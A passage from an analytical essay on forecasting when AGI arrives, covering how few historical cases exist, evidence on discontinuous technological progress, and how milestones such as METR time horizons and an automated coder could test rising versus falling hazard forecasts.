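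Eleven cases would be too few even if the list were complete. Suppose researchers compared the hazard before and after a given number of years of effort, with equally many successes in each period. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fivefold jump at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 12 successes in total. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling, they would need about 65. Researchers therefore don't know whether the hazards of ambitious technologies usually rise, fall or jump.

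There is better evidence on the related question of how often a technology suddenly improves. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Chess programs, for example, gained a little over five years' worth of progress at once in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, though it had not finished investigating. It saw no convincing reason to expect such a jump for AGI but considered the question open.

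Smooth improvement in a model's ability is only weak evidence against a jump in the hazard, because many problems can still come within the model's reach in the same few months, as may have happened in mathematics.

### What milestones can test

Nearer milestones are better tests than AGI because forecasters give them higher hazards and disagree more about them. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland published forecasts in August for the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's human programmers. If it has not arrived by the end of 2028, the odds shift towards Lifland's forecast by a factor of about 2.6. Two years without AGI shift the odds between the rising and falling AGI hazards by a factor of only 1.12.

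A continuous measure is even more informative, because every new model adds a data point. Suppose one forecaster expects METR's time horizon for software tasks to keep doubling every 3.5 months, and another expects the pace to halve immediately. After a year, the first expects the horizon to have grown nearly elevenfold and the second 3.3-fold. If the measurement is typically off by a factor of two, a result that exactly matches one prediction favours it by about 4 to 1. After two years, an exact match favours it by more than 350 to 1. These odds apply only to the speed of progress, not to how much more progress AGI requires.

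A fall in the hazard rate that begins in the 2030s is hard to test in advance, because a forecaster who expects it may predict the same progress until 2030 as one who doesn't. Testing the reason given for the fall is more useful.

| Reason for the shape | What to expect by 2030 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard falls because compute growth slows | Developers whose compute grows more slowly also improve their models more slowly | Progress keeps its pace after compute growth slows |
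| Hazard falls because AGI is either close or very hard | Easy milestones fall quickly, and the rest resist several generations of models | Each new model keeps solving problems that defeated the last one |
| Hazard rises because AI does the research | Progress speeds up without faster growth in compute | AI does most of the research and progress doesn't speed up |

For the first row, orders for chips and power are the most useful early data, because factories and data centres take years to build. If orders in 2028 imply that compute will grow by only 50% a year from 2030, a forecaster can lower the later hazard before progress slows. This is justified only if progress depends closely on compute, which Anthropic's recent acceleration gives some reason to doubt.

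The 51 conjectures left on Bloom's list offer a small-scale test of the second row. If several new generations of models solve almost none of them, that would suggest AI can exhaust the problems within its reach and then stall. This would be only modest evidence for a later fall in the hazard of AGI, because the conjectures cover one narrow kind of work.

The third row can be tested most directly once a superhuman AI researcher exists. Tadepalli objected that the step from there to AI that outperforms experts in every field might be slow. The chance of a full year passing without that second step is 14% if its hazard is 2 a year, and 95% if its hazard is 0.05 a year. One such year would therefore favour the slow second step by 7 to 1, and two would favour it by nearly 50 to 1.
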